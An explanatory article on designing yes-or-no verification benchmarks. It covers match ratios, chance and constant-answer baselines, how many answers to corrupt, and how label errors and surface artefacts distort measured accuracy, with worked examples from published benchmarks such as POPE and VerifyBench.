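# Balancing correct and corrupted answers in yes-or-no benchmarks: guessing, chance baselines and measured accuracy

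## Yes-or-no benchmarks and how they can be guessed

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Often the model has to produce the answer itself, but in a yes-or-no benchmark each question comes with a proposed answer, and the model only has to judge whether it is right. The proposed answer can be the output of a computer program, the solution to a mathematics problem or a statement about a photograph.

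*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), an overview of work that uses large language models (LLMs) as graders, describes the yes-or-no format as a judgment on one statement with only two fixed responses. Having only two responses makes a test easy to score but also easy to guess, and how well guessing works depends on the share of proposed answers that are right. When nearly all of them are right, a model can score very well by approving everything. Designers therefore corrupt some of the correct answers, often until right and wrong ones are about equally common.

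### One program, one claimed output

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, collected 800 short Python functions, each with an input and the output that the function really returns. One of them, with the variable names changed, runs as follows:

```
def f(text):
    text = text.rstrip("a")
    text = text.rstrip("e")
    return text
```

The command `rstrip` removes all consecutive copies of a given letter from the right end of a text. Suppose the input is "xxxxaaee" and the claimed output is "xxxx". The model has to answer "match" if the program returns that output and "mismatch" if it does not.

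The first `rstrip` removes nothing, because the text ends in "e", not "a". The next one removes the two e's, so the program returns "xxxxaa", and the right verdict on the claimed output "xxxx" is "mismatch". Stripping both letters without regard to order gives "xxxx", and GPT-4 made this mistake when Gu and colleagues had it predict the output. If the claimed output were "xxxxaa", the right verdict would be "match".

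Programs are a convenient example because a computer can check the answer by running them, but yes-or-no benchmarks also use other material. In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), a language model sees a written specification, an input and a program's output, but not the code, and answers CORRECT or INCORRECT. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a long research report or the log of a coding session and decides whether the work meets one given requirement. In *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the model sees a reasoning question, a reference answer and another model's response, and judges whether the response is correct.

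### Items, samples and the four outcomes

Each such judgment is called an item. The function above with the claimed output "xxxx" is one item, and the same function with "xxxxaa" would be another. Each item's correct label is either "match" or "mismatch". The match ratio, p, is the share of items whose correct label is "match".

A sample is one unit of the test and contains one or more items. (In statistics, the word means a whole set of data.) In the simplest design, each sample contains one item. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on generating new reasoning problems, uses larger samples in one check. A judge model receives five trials in shuffled order, two with the answer that a program computed and three with altered answers, and must classify at least four correctly. These trials form one sample of five items with a match ratio of 2/5, or 0.4.

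An item can end in four ways, depending on its label and on what the model answers:

| | Model answers "match" | Model answers "mismatch" |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer shown is right** (label: match) | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **The answer shown is wrong** (label: mismatch) | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Accuracy, the most familiar score, is the number of true positives and true negatives divided by the number of all items. It lumps the two rows of the table together. Two other rates keep them apart, and Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning*, give the standard formulas:

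- The true positive rate (TPR) is TP / (TP + FN), the share of matches that the model accepts. Other names for it are recall and sensitivity.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is TN / (TN + FP), the share of mismatches that the model rejects. Its other name is specificity.

Some authors report the false positive rate instead of the TNR. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), for instance, defines it as the fraction of incorrect answers that a verifier accepts, which equals 1 − TNR. Readers also need to check which label an author treats as "positive", because work on error detection often uses it for errors, which swaps TPR and TNR.

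Accuracy follows from the two rates once the match ratio is known:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

This is a weighted average, so with a match ratio of 0.8, the model's behaviour on matches counts four times as much as its behaviour on mismatches.

### What guessing is worth

Take a guesser that ignores the item completely and answers "match" with some fixed probability q. It accepts a share q of the matches, so its TPR is q. It accepts the same share of the mismatches, since it cannot tell them apart, and so its TNR is 1 − q. Put into the formula, this gives

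expected accuracy = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

A coin-flip guesser has q = 1/2, so its expected accuracy is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 50%, whatever the match ratio. A constant answerer, which gives the same answer to every item, scores p if that answer is "match" (q = 1) and 1 − p if it is "mismatch" (q = 0). The best constant answerer therefore scores the larger of p and 1 − p. Expected accuracy is linear in q, so mixing the two answers at random never gives a higher expected accuracy than always choosing the more common one.

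Now suppose a benchmark contains 200 program outputs, 160 of them correct. The match ratio is 0.8. A model that always answers "match" is right 160 times and scores 80%, having read neither the programs nor the outputs. Other strategies do as follows, on average where chance plays a part:

| Strategy | Right on the 160 matches | Right on the 40 mismatches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "match" | 160 | 0 | 80% |
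| Always "mismatch" | 0 | 40 | 20% |
| Coin flip | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| "Match" at random, 80% of the time | 128 | 8 | 68% |
| Reads the programs, judges 75% of each kind correctly | 120 | 30 | 75% |

The last row is the awkward one. A model with real but imperfect skill ends up five points behind a model with none. Accuracy alone would rank them the wrong way round. The two rates show what is going on, since the constant answerer has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%, while the model that reads has 75% on both. (Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, puts them at 50% and 75%.)

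The strategy in the fourth row copies the mix of labels, but it still scores lower than always giving the more common answer. *Crystal Structure Based Graph Neural Network And LLM Multi-Modal Approach* (2026), on predicting the magnetic order of materials, compares the same strategies for a task with four possible answers, the most common of which covers 59.48% of the data. Choosing evenly among the four gives 25% accuracy, guessing in proportion to their frequency gives 46.13%, and always naming the most common one, a strategy called Zero Rule, gives 59.48%.

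Giving the same answer every time scores well only if that answer is the more common correct one. Always answering "mismatch" on the 200 outputs scores only 20%. But a model can favor the more common answer without a guessing strategy, for instance because its training has left it inclined to agree with whatever it sees. Designers also get an unbalanced mix by default. The outputs in CRUXEval come from running the functions, so they are all correct. Shown unchanged as claimed outputs, they would make a benchmark with p = 1, on which a model that always answers "match" would score 100%.

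Wrong answers can also outnumber correct ones. Yan and colleagues built a harder version of VerifyBench from cases where strong models disagreed. It contains 291 correct responses and 709 wrong ones, so rejecting every response gives 70.9% accuracy.

### Why not have the model write the answer?

Removing the proposed answer makes guessing much harder. Gu and colleagues also use their functions this way, giving the model the program and the input and asking it to write the output. A blind guess then has almost no chance of being right, since an answer such as "xxxxaa" is one of about 309 million strings of six lowercase letters. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) is a current test in the same style, in which a model must write either a program's complete final output or the values of its variables at a given point in the run.

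Free-form questions can also be guessable. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, call a task vulnerable to guessing when random, heuristic or half-informed guesses can succeed in place of doing the task, and list small answer spaces among the causes. A function that returns only True or False has only two possible answers, however the question is worded. Even "xxxxaa" is much easier to guess for someone who notices that `rstrip` can only shorten a text from the right, which leaves nine possible outputs, including the empty string.

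Mathematicians have had the same problem. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) had to write research-level questions with "unguessable" answers, meaning roughly that a reader who made several guesses without working out the answer should have no realistic chance of getting it right. This was sometimes hard because several questions had very few possible answers.

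Free-form questions are usually much harder to answer correctly by luck, but one reason to use yes-or-no questions is that they are easier to score. A program can compare "match" or "mismatch" with the label without having to interpret the answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for benchmark designers that shows why free text is harder to score. The scoring has to allow for different wordings of the same answer and for redundant words around it. If a language model does the grading, the checklist also calls for evidence that the model is accurate, consistent with itself and in agreement with people.

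The scoring argument is fairly weak for program outputs. A computer can check a predicted output by running the program, and *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) gives ease of checking as one reason for choosing free-form output prediction. The argument is much stronger for a research report of several thousand words. Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels for such material because people can assign them reproducibly, whereas a graded scale has to be designed and then needs a good deal of subjective calibration.

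The better reason is that researchers often want to measure the skill of checking answers. A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects proposed solutions. Developers use verifiers in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and the verifier's yes or no determines the reward. According to *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a faulty verifier can cause training to repeatedly reward a violation or throw away a valid solution. Anyone choosing a verifier needs to know how often it accepts right answers (the TPR) and how often it rejects wrong ones (the TNR).

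A free-form test would not supply these numbers. *RankAlign* (2025) treats answering a question and recognising whether a proposed answer is correct as separate problems, and a model can be better at one than the other. Tambon and Papadakis have their models check a given output because they expect this to be simpler than producing the output from scratch. A high score on "match or mismatch" is therefore evidence about how well a model checks outputs, and only indirect evidence about whether it could have produced them.

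### The choices left to the designer

Anyone who chooses the yes-or-no form must also choose the match ratio. In the example, turning 60 of the 160 correct outputs into wrong ones would leave 100 of each label, and always giving the same answer would score 50% instead of 80%. No other ratio would lower that score further, because the more common label always makes up at least half of the items.

Guessing earns about half marks on single yes-or-no items, which is why the number of items per sample matters. If a model earns credit only for getting several judgments right in the same sample, a guesser has to be lucky several times. The strictest version, all-or-nothing scoring, requires every item in the sample to be right. Grouping items leaves fewer units to score, so 200 outputs in groups of five make only 40 samples. It also doesn't correct an imbalance between true and false answers. Each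 exam question in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) contains four true-or-false statements, and a candidate who gives the same four answers to every question can still benefit from such an imbalance.

The chance baseline is the score expected from a stated guessing strategy that uses no knowledge of the task. The choice of baseline doesn't change the test, but it can reverse how a result is interpreted. A score of 80% on the 200 outputs is 30 points better than a coin flip but no better than the constant answerer.

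## Corrupting answers to reach an even match ratio

In the example of 200 program outputs, turning 60 of the 160 correct ones into wrong ones would give an even split. Corrupting exactly 60 may still leave too many correct answers, because some corruptions leave the answer correct. For example, suppose a corruption swaps two neighbouring letters at random. In the output "xxxxaa", four of the five neighbouring pairs are identical letters, so four times out of five the swap changes nothing and the answer is still right.

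### How many answers to corrupt

Let c be the share of outputs that are initially correct, and q the share that the designer corrupts, chosen at random from all outputs. Let s be the chance that corrupting a correct output makes it wrong. Assume that wrong outputs stay wrong when corrupted, which is usually safe because a random change rarely produces the right answer.

The corruption then reaches a share cq of all outputs that were correct, and cqs of them become wrong. What remains is the match ratio:

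p = c − cqs = c(1 − qs)

Setting p to one half and solving for q gives

q = (1 − 0.5/c) / s

If every output is correct at the start (c = 1) and nine corruptions in ten work (s = 0.9), the designer has to corrupt 0.5/0.9, or about 56% of the outputs. If only 80% are correct at the start, the figure is 0.375/0.9, or about 42%. For the 200 outputs this means corrupting about 83, of which about 67 were correct. Some 60 of those become wrong, and 100 correct outputs are left. A designer who already knows which outputs are correct can leave the wrong ones alone and corrupt just the 67. (The formula stays the same, with q now a share of the correct outputs.)

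Corrupting half of the answers would give a match ratio of 0.55 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. Both errors are tolerable, but they go in opposite directions, so no single rule of thumb corrects both.

Corruption can't produce an even ratio if the formula gives a q below 0 or above 1. If c is below one half, q is negative because wrong answers are already in the majority, and the designer has to drop some of them or add correct ones. If s is too low, q is above 1. When all outputs start out correct, at least half of the corruptions must work, which rules out the letter swap for texts like "xxxxaa".

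Barmina, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *DaLA*, measured s for a benchmark in which models judge whether Danish sentences are acceptable. They wrote functions that each insert one typical mistake into a correct sentence, such as confusing the verbs *ligge* and *lægge* ("lie" and "lay"). They ran a grammar checker on the corrupted sentences, and a native speaker reviewed those where it had not found the intended error (only a subset for two very common types). The *ligge*/*lægge* corruption always worked. Replacing "he" or "she" with "it", or the reverse, worked 82.4% of the time, and corrupting genitives worked 80% of the time. The mean over the 13 types they checked was 95.7%.

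The standard version of DaLA pairs 1,664 correct sentences with one corrupted copy each, so its nominal match ratio is 50%. If 4.3% of the copies are still acceptable Danish, the true ratio is about 52%. If all the corruptions were genitive errors, it would be 60%.

When an answer has only one correct form, the designer can make s equal to 1. *VeRA* does this for whole numbers in its check of a judge model by adding a nonzero offset to the program's answer. For the letter swap, the designer need only compare the result with the original and try again if nothing has changed.

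A published corruption rate isn't enough to calculate the match ratio, which also depends on c. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score the individual steps of a piece of reasoning. They had a Llama 3 model write 5,000 solutions to mathematics problems, five for each of 1,000 problems. They then corrupted half of the solutions by prompting the same model to put a plausible error, such as a flipped sign, into the middle of a correct solution. They reviewed 200 corrupted solutions by hand, and all those they validated ended in a wrong answer, so s was close to 1. But some of the uncorrupted solutions could also be wrong, because the model makes mistakes without being prompted to. If 90% of the original 5,000 solutions were correct, corrupting 2,500 correct ones would leave 2,000, a match ratio of 40%. Shihab and colleagues avoided mislabelling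 these accidental errors by comparing every final answer with the known solution. After filtering, they kept 4,687 solutions.

### Why aim for one half?

The simplest argument for an even split is that it minimizes the score a model can get by always giving the same answer. Unbalanced labels also reward constant answers when researchers compare automatic graders with human ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 70% of questions correctly. A grader that approves every answer will agree with the human verdicts 70% of the time.

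An even split also makes the label as uncertain as possible for someone who hasn't looked at the item. Information theory measures this uncertainty by entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. Each label also has one bit at p = 0.5. At p = 0.8 each has 0.72 bits, so the labels of the 200 unbalanced outputs have about 144 bits in total, the same as 144 balanced items. At p = 1 each has zero bits, because the right verdict is known before the test begins.

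For anyone who wants to know a model's TPR and TNR, precision is probably the best argument. Only mismatches provide evidence about the TNR, so a test with few of them measures it badly, however large the test is as a whole. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

√(r(1 − r) / n)

where r is the true rate and n the number of items with the relevant label. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the model's TNR is 0.9. If only 10 items are wrong, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points, and the measured TNR can only move in steps of 10. If 500 are wrong, it is 1.3 points. The price is a slightly less precise TPR. If that rate is also 0.9, its standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.3 points as the matches drop from 990 to 500.

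The following table gives all these quantities for 1,000 items and a model with both rates at 0.9:

| Match ratio | Best constant answerer | Entropy per label | Standard error of TPR | Standard error of TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.08 bits | 1.0 points | 9.5 points |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.72 bits | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.97 bits | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

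Most of the gain comes from the first reductions in the match ratio. Lowering the ratio from 0.99 to 0.8 cuts the error of the true negative rate (TNR) by more than three quarters, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 hardly changes the error. The score of a model that always answers yes, however, falls steadily, by one percentage point for each percentage point the ratio drops.

An even split doesn't always give the most precise estimate of balanced accuracy. If a model has a TPR of 0.99 and a TNR of 0.8, its verdicts vary much more on mismatches than on matches, and the estimate is most precise when about 80% of the items are mismatches. Nobody knows these rates before running the test, and they differ from model to model, so an even split is a sensible default. The split doesn't have to match the conditions of use, where wrong answers may be rare.

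### The even mix in the Is-It-Valid argument

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also uses an even mix, to prove mathematically that a language model must generate errors if it is bad at telling them from valid statements. The proof uses a yes-or-no problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid statements, sampled as often as they occur in the training data, and the other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from all plausible errors.

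The problem is a proof device, not a benchmark, and its match ratio is one half because Kalai and colleagues define it that way. Picking dates uniformly would give a match ratio of 1/365, since only one of the 365 dates is a person's birthday.

To use a language model as a classifier, they look at the probability with which it would generate a given statement. The classifier accepts the statement if this probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. It can then go wrong in two ways:

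- It accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mix, because the errors share one half of it equally. But the model generates this one with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much.
- It rejects a valid statement. Such a statement makes up half as much of the mix as of the training data. A well-calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold, taken together, about the same total probability as the training data does. The valid ones can account for very little of it, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors, so again the model generates errors about twice as often as the classifier makes this mistake.

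Adding the two cases gives the result:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both corrections are small in the cases that interest Kalai and colleagues, such as birthdays missing from the training data.

The factor of 2 comes from the half weights. For a mix with match ratio p, the same proof gives a factor of 1 divided by the larger of p and 1 − p. This factor is 1.25 at a ratio of 0.8 and is highest at one half. The larger of p and 1 − p is also the best score a guesser can get by always giving the same answer, so the factor is largest for the mix where such guessers score lowest.

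### Where the wrong answers come from

Benchmarks can reach the same ratio with very different wrong answers. The easiest way to create them is to reuse real values from other records. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) replaced the manufacturer in approximately half of 500 Amazon product listings with a different real one from elsewhere in the data. GPT-4o-mini then had to detect the wrong manufacturers.

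Shrestha also tried a rule that rejects a listing whenever the manufacturer's name is missing from the product title. The rule caught every swap but also rejected 189 correct listings, and 56.4% of its rejections were right. From these published scores, the number of swaps works out to 244 and the match ratio to 51.2%. GPT-4o-mini accepted about 83% of the correct listings and rejected 84% of the swapped ones, while the rule accepted only 26% of the correct ones.

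Swapping needs no human labelling, and each false entry is still the name of a real manufacturer. But Shrestha notes that random swaps tend to produce clearly implausible combinations, whereas real catalogue errors are subtler.

Another of Shrestha's tests also uses random pairing. The model decides whether entries from two shops describe the same product. The true pairs come from an existing list and the false ones are random combinations, making a balanced set of 2,194 pairs. A widely used version of the same data has 1,028 true pairs and 8,547 false ones, so always answering "no" is right 89% of the time.

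For questions about images, a designer can ask about things that aren't there. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which tests whether models that take both images and text report objects that aren't in an image. The original version uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which people have marked the objects in each picture. Each photograph comes with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. Li and colleagues chose this 1:1 ratio explicitly to balance the labels.

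POPE has three variants, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

- Random: any objects that are not in the photograph.
- Popular: the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection but missing from this photograph.
- Adversarial: the missing objects that most often appear together with the ones in the photograph. A picture of a desk with a laptop and a keyboard might get a question about a mouse.

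Each variant has 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,500 with the answer "no". *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) counts 27,000 questions in total, including those from two further image collections. *Beyond Logits* (2026) uses more than 20,000 of these questions to test a method against hallucination.

Because the questions were balanced, MultiModal-GPT, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, scored exactly 50% by answering "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial variants. The best model, InstructBLIP, scored 74.4% in the adversarial variant, with a TPR of 93% and a TNR of 55%. If there had been nine present objects for every absent one, the same rates would have given InstructBLIP 89.5% and MultiModal-GPT 90%.

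The choice of absent objects mattered as well. InstructBLIP's accuracy was 88.7% in the random variant and 81.4% in the popular one, against 74.4% in the adversarial one. The match ratio was the same throughout and the TPR barely moved, so nearly all of the drop came from the TNR, which fell from 84% to 69% and then to 55%. An even match ratio therefore doesn't fix how hard a benchmark is. (Nor is POPE's ratio quite what it seems: some of its labels are wrong, and after Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, corrected them and removed ambiguous questions, about 43% of the remaining answers were "yes".)

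The most laborious way is to collect mistakes that models make on their own. For VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues selected 8,000 reasoning questions, 2,000 for each of four answer types: numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice letters and free text. They had 22 models answer every question, producing 176,000 responses. A Llama model provisionally labelled each response correct or incorrect, and the researchers kept two of each per question. At least two people then labelled each of the remaining responses, and another person settled disagreements.

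This should have given an even split, but the Llama model's guesses were biased and the human labels were unbalanced. Yan and colleagues therefore discarded responses until they had 250 questions of each type, each with one correct and one wrong response. The resulting 2,000 items have a match ratio of exactly 50%, both overall and within each answer type, so a model can't gain anything by, say, rejecting all the algebraic expressions.

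Yan and colleagues did not balance the harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, and kept its natural surplus of wrong responses. It comes from about 1.45 million responses by 18 models, filtered for cases where five strong judge models split three to two. According to Yan and colleagues, larger models are more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, so disputed cases mostly involve wrong answers.

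| Benchmark | Source of the wrong answers | Items | Match ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaLA (Barmina and colleagues) | One typical mistake in a copy of each sentence | 3,328 | 50% on paper, about 52% allowing for failed corruptions |
| Brand test (Shrestha) | Another listing's manufacturer | 500 | 51.2% |
| POPE, each variant (Li and colleagues) | Objects not in the photograph | 3,000 | 50% |
| VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | Mistakes by 22 models | 2,000 | 50% |
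| VerifyBench-Hard (Yan and colleagues) | Mistakes by 18 models | 1,000 | 29.1% |

Natural mistakes test a verifier better than corrupted answers do, because they are what it will have to catch. But labeling them takes a lot of work, and balancing them with correct answers means discarding most of the material. Corrupting an answer provides the label with almost no extra work, and the designer can produce as many wrong answers as the formula requires. However, a model may learn to detect the corruption instead of the error.

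### Random corruption or a fixed quota

A designer who wants half of the answers to be wrong can flip a coin for each item or corrupt a fixed number of them. With coin flips, the match ratio varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability of corrupting an answer and n is the number of items. For 500 items this is 2.2 percentage points, or about 11 items, so getting 244 corrupted answers instead of 250 is unremarkable. For 40 items it is 8 points. In a sample of five items, all the labels will be the same about one time in 16.

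A fixed quota removes this variation. In POPE, three of the six objects for each photograph are absent from it. In VerifyBench, one of the two responses to each question is wrong, and in VeRA's check, three of the five answers given to the judge are altered. Always giving the same answer then scores exactly the share of items for which the quota makes that answer correct.

When the wrong responses are mistakes that models actually made, a quota for each question also prevents the model being tested from using a question's difficulty to guess the label. Models make more mistakes on hard questions, so without a quota, a question that looks hard is more likely to come with a wrong response. Including each question once with a right response and once with a wrong one removes this correlation. Corrupting correct answers by coin flip also removes it on average, because the flip doesn't depend on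 the question's difficulty.

The drawback is that the labels within a group now depend on each other, so a guesser who knows the quota can work out some verdicts from others. This only matters if the model sees the items together, as the judge in VeRA's check does. A model that gets one POPE question at a time and has no memory of the others can't make these inferences.

When a model sees several items together, one compromise is to fix the total number of mismatches but let the number in each sample vary. With 200 outputs in 40 samples of five, the designer can prepare exactly 100 mismatches, shuffle all the items and divide them among the samples. A model that always gives the same answer still gets exactly 50% of the items right, but nobody can tell from the design how many mismatches a particular sample contains.

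Even the overall match ratio doesn't have to be exactly one half. At 0.55, a constant answerer gains five points, the entropy is still 0.99 bits per label, and the standard error of the TNR in the 1,000-item example rises from 1.34 to 1.41 points. Forcing an exact balance can do more harm than that. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a set of 1,500 records for a task in which a model predicts whether a change to a problem will flip its answer. The target was 50/50, but there were too few unique records with the rarer label, and for one Llama model the set ended at 42.5/57.5. Exact balance would have required repeating records or dropping about 225 of the 1,500.

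## Checking that corrupted answers are wrong and cannot be spotted without the task

A benchmark with an even match ratio can still have two faults. Some of the supposed mismatches may be right, because the corruption failed or the original label was wrong. These wrong labels mostly lower the scores of good models. The corrupted answers may also look so odd that a model can reject them without doing the task, which raises the scores of bad models.

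### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test has 500 matches and 500 supposed mismatches, but 50 of these mismatches (10%) are actually correct answers. A perfect judge answers "match" on those 50 items and is marked wrong each time, so it scores 95%. Its measured TPR is 100% but its measured TNR is only 90%, which makes it look slightly too willing to accept wrong answers.

More generally, let e be the share of wrong labels among the mismatches and f the share among the matches. If the model does equally well on mislabelled items and on the others, then

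measured balanced accuracy − 50% = (1 − e − f) × (true balanced accuracy − 50%)

In the example, the factor is 0.9. A perfect judge drops from 100% to 95%, a model with a true balanced accuracy of 80% drops to 77%, and a coin flip stays at 50%. The differences between models shrink, but their ranking stays the same.

A model can score above 95% on this test only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels. One that detects the alterations and rejects every altered answer, even those that are still right, would score 100%, higher than a perfect judge.

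### How new labels changed the POPE rankings

Models often make mistakes on the same items as the people who wrote the labels, which can also change the models' ranking. POPE's questions are about whether an object is in a photograph, and their labels come from MSCOCO's human annotators. In Neuhaus and Hein's study, two people rechecked all 500 photographs and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

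| POPE's label | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (the same questions in all variants) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random variant | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular variant | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial variant | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all variants | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels come from counting something similar or related as the object, such as a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, or a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels come from objects the annotators overlooked, such as people behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous questions depend on definitions, for example whether a teddy bear is a bear.

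Wrong and ambiguous "no" labels are more common in the popular and adversarial variants, which ask about objects that are frequent or usually appear with the ones in the picture. Such objects make the questions harder, but they are also more likely to actually be in the picture. Checking that an answer is wrong therefore takes more care when the answer is more plausible.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and compared 17 models on both versions. They ranked the models by F1, POPE's main metric, which is the harmonic mean of the TPR and of precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right). The leader fell to tenth place, and the model in twelfth place rose to second:

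| Model | Labels | TPR | TNR | F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | original | 93.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | corrected | 99.0% | 86.1% | 91.3% | 10 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | original | 83.1% | 95.7% | 88.7% | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | corrected | 93.4% | 96.1% | 94.1% | 2 |

The larger model answers "yes" less often. With the original labels, it seemed to miss 254 of the 1,500 objects labelled as present, but with the corrected labels it missed only 78. The smaller model had answered "yes" for 93.5% of the objects originally labelled as present, including some that were not there, so the correction raised its score less. The two models had almost the same balanced accuracy with the original labels (89.4% for the larger, 89.5% for the smaller), but were about two points apart with the corrected ones (94.7% and 92.6%).

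Some of this shift may come from removing the ambiguous questions, and two other people would probably have judged different questions ambiguous. But the outright errors also matter, because even on the unambiguous questions, a perfect judge would score only about 94% against POPE's original labels.

Wrong labels distort results most when models make few mistakes. In the random variant, Ovis2-8B had 22 false positives under the original labels and 45 under the corrected ones. The count nearly doubled for most of the other models.

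### Making sure the corruption worked

A designer who creates the wrong answers can check each one while making it. For *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) built an artificial collection of published measurements to test methods for finding errors. They generated reports for 400 invented materials, with values that scatter by about 10% to imitate measurements from different laboratories. They then added errors such as wrong units, misread digits and values belonging to another material, until a chosen share of the records was wrong. They discarded any change smaller than 0.02 decades, a factor of about 1.05, because it was indistinguishable from measurement error.

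Both rules also make sense for yes-or-no benchmarks. A designer who counts wrong answers instead of attempted corruptions gets the intended match ratio without estimating how often corruption works. A minimum size for corruptions excludes changes within the task's tolerance. If a program returns 3.14159 and the benchmark accepts answers to two decimal places, changing the output to 3.14162 doesn't create a mismatch.

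Wrong test values can make an improvement look smaller than it is. In the same data, cleaning the training data cut a prediction model's true error on new materials by 22%, but the reduction appeared to be only 16% when measured against uncleaned test values.

Test cases can show that a corrupted program is wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 insert subtle bugs into correct solutions to programming problems and kept only those where the original test cases confirmed a bug. They took 325 of these and added correct solutions to 325 other problems. Two programmers then reviewed each solution. For 32 of the 650 problems, the programmers disagreed with each other or with the label, and a computer science lecturer decided. The researchers dropped two problems because the output depended on the interpreter.

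A solution can also contain a real error and still end in the right answer. This happened in four of the 95 corrupted solutions in another part of FindTheFlaws, which covers mathematics, science and finance. The designer has to decide whether the question is about the reasoning, which makes such an item a mismatch, or only about the final answer, which makes it a match.

### Wrong captions that models could spot without the image

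If a program returns "hello world", swapping two neighbouring letters can give "hlelo world", which is certainly wrong but looks suspicious even without the program. To find such problems, a designer can measure a blind baseline, the score of a system that doesn't get the information the task requires. For program outputs, this means showing the system the claimed output without the program.

Several benchmarks tested whether models understand how the parts of a scene fit together by showing an image and asking for the caption that describes it. The designers made the wrong captions by rule, replacing a word, swapping two words or shuffling the word order. In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions to two language models that never saw the images. One, Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other rates its grammar. When the caption with the higher rating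 was always chosen, a blind model came first on nine of ten tasks, ahead of 17 models that saw the images.

Many of the wrong captions were nonsense, such as "The grass is eating the horse", or ungrammatical, such as "Books the looking at people are". Others contained an added "no" or "not". When Hsieh and colleagues trained an image-and-text model with these negated captions, it scored 99.5% on captions of that type, compared with 61.2% for a model trained without them. The same training changed the score by less than one point on the three groups of captions in SugarCrepe, their new benchmark, so it had apparently taught the model very little beyond how to detect the negation.

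They built the wrong captions for SugarCrepe in three stages:

1. ChatGPT rewrote correct captions so that they described a different scene but remained sensible and grammatical.
2. People compared the new captions with the images and removed those that were still true. Changing "child" to "girl" in "a man and a child sitting on a sofa", for instance, may leave the caption correct.
3. The researchers calculated how much higher the correct caption scored than the wrong one, once for plausibility and once for grammar. They sorted the pairs into a grid of 100 × 100 cells by these two differences. From each cell they kept as many pairs as from its mirror image, where both differences have the opposite sign.

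After the third stage, the more plausible caption is wrong as often as it is right. On the resulting 7,512 pairs, Vera scored between 49.2% and 49.6%, depending on the type of change, and the grammar model scored 50.0%.

These scores follow from how the benchmark was built, so they are not evidence that the captions are free of other traces. People wrote the correct captions and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so a model that recognises ChatGPT's style might still do well without the images. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the two biases they removed may not be the only ones.

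### Legal questions with the question hidden

One remedy is to remove every item that a model gets right without seeing the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four options and tried to pick the correct one eight times per question, with the options in a random order each time. Ovcharov rejected every question that the model got right at least five times. A random guesser, with a 25% chance on each trial, would do this for only 2.7% of questions.

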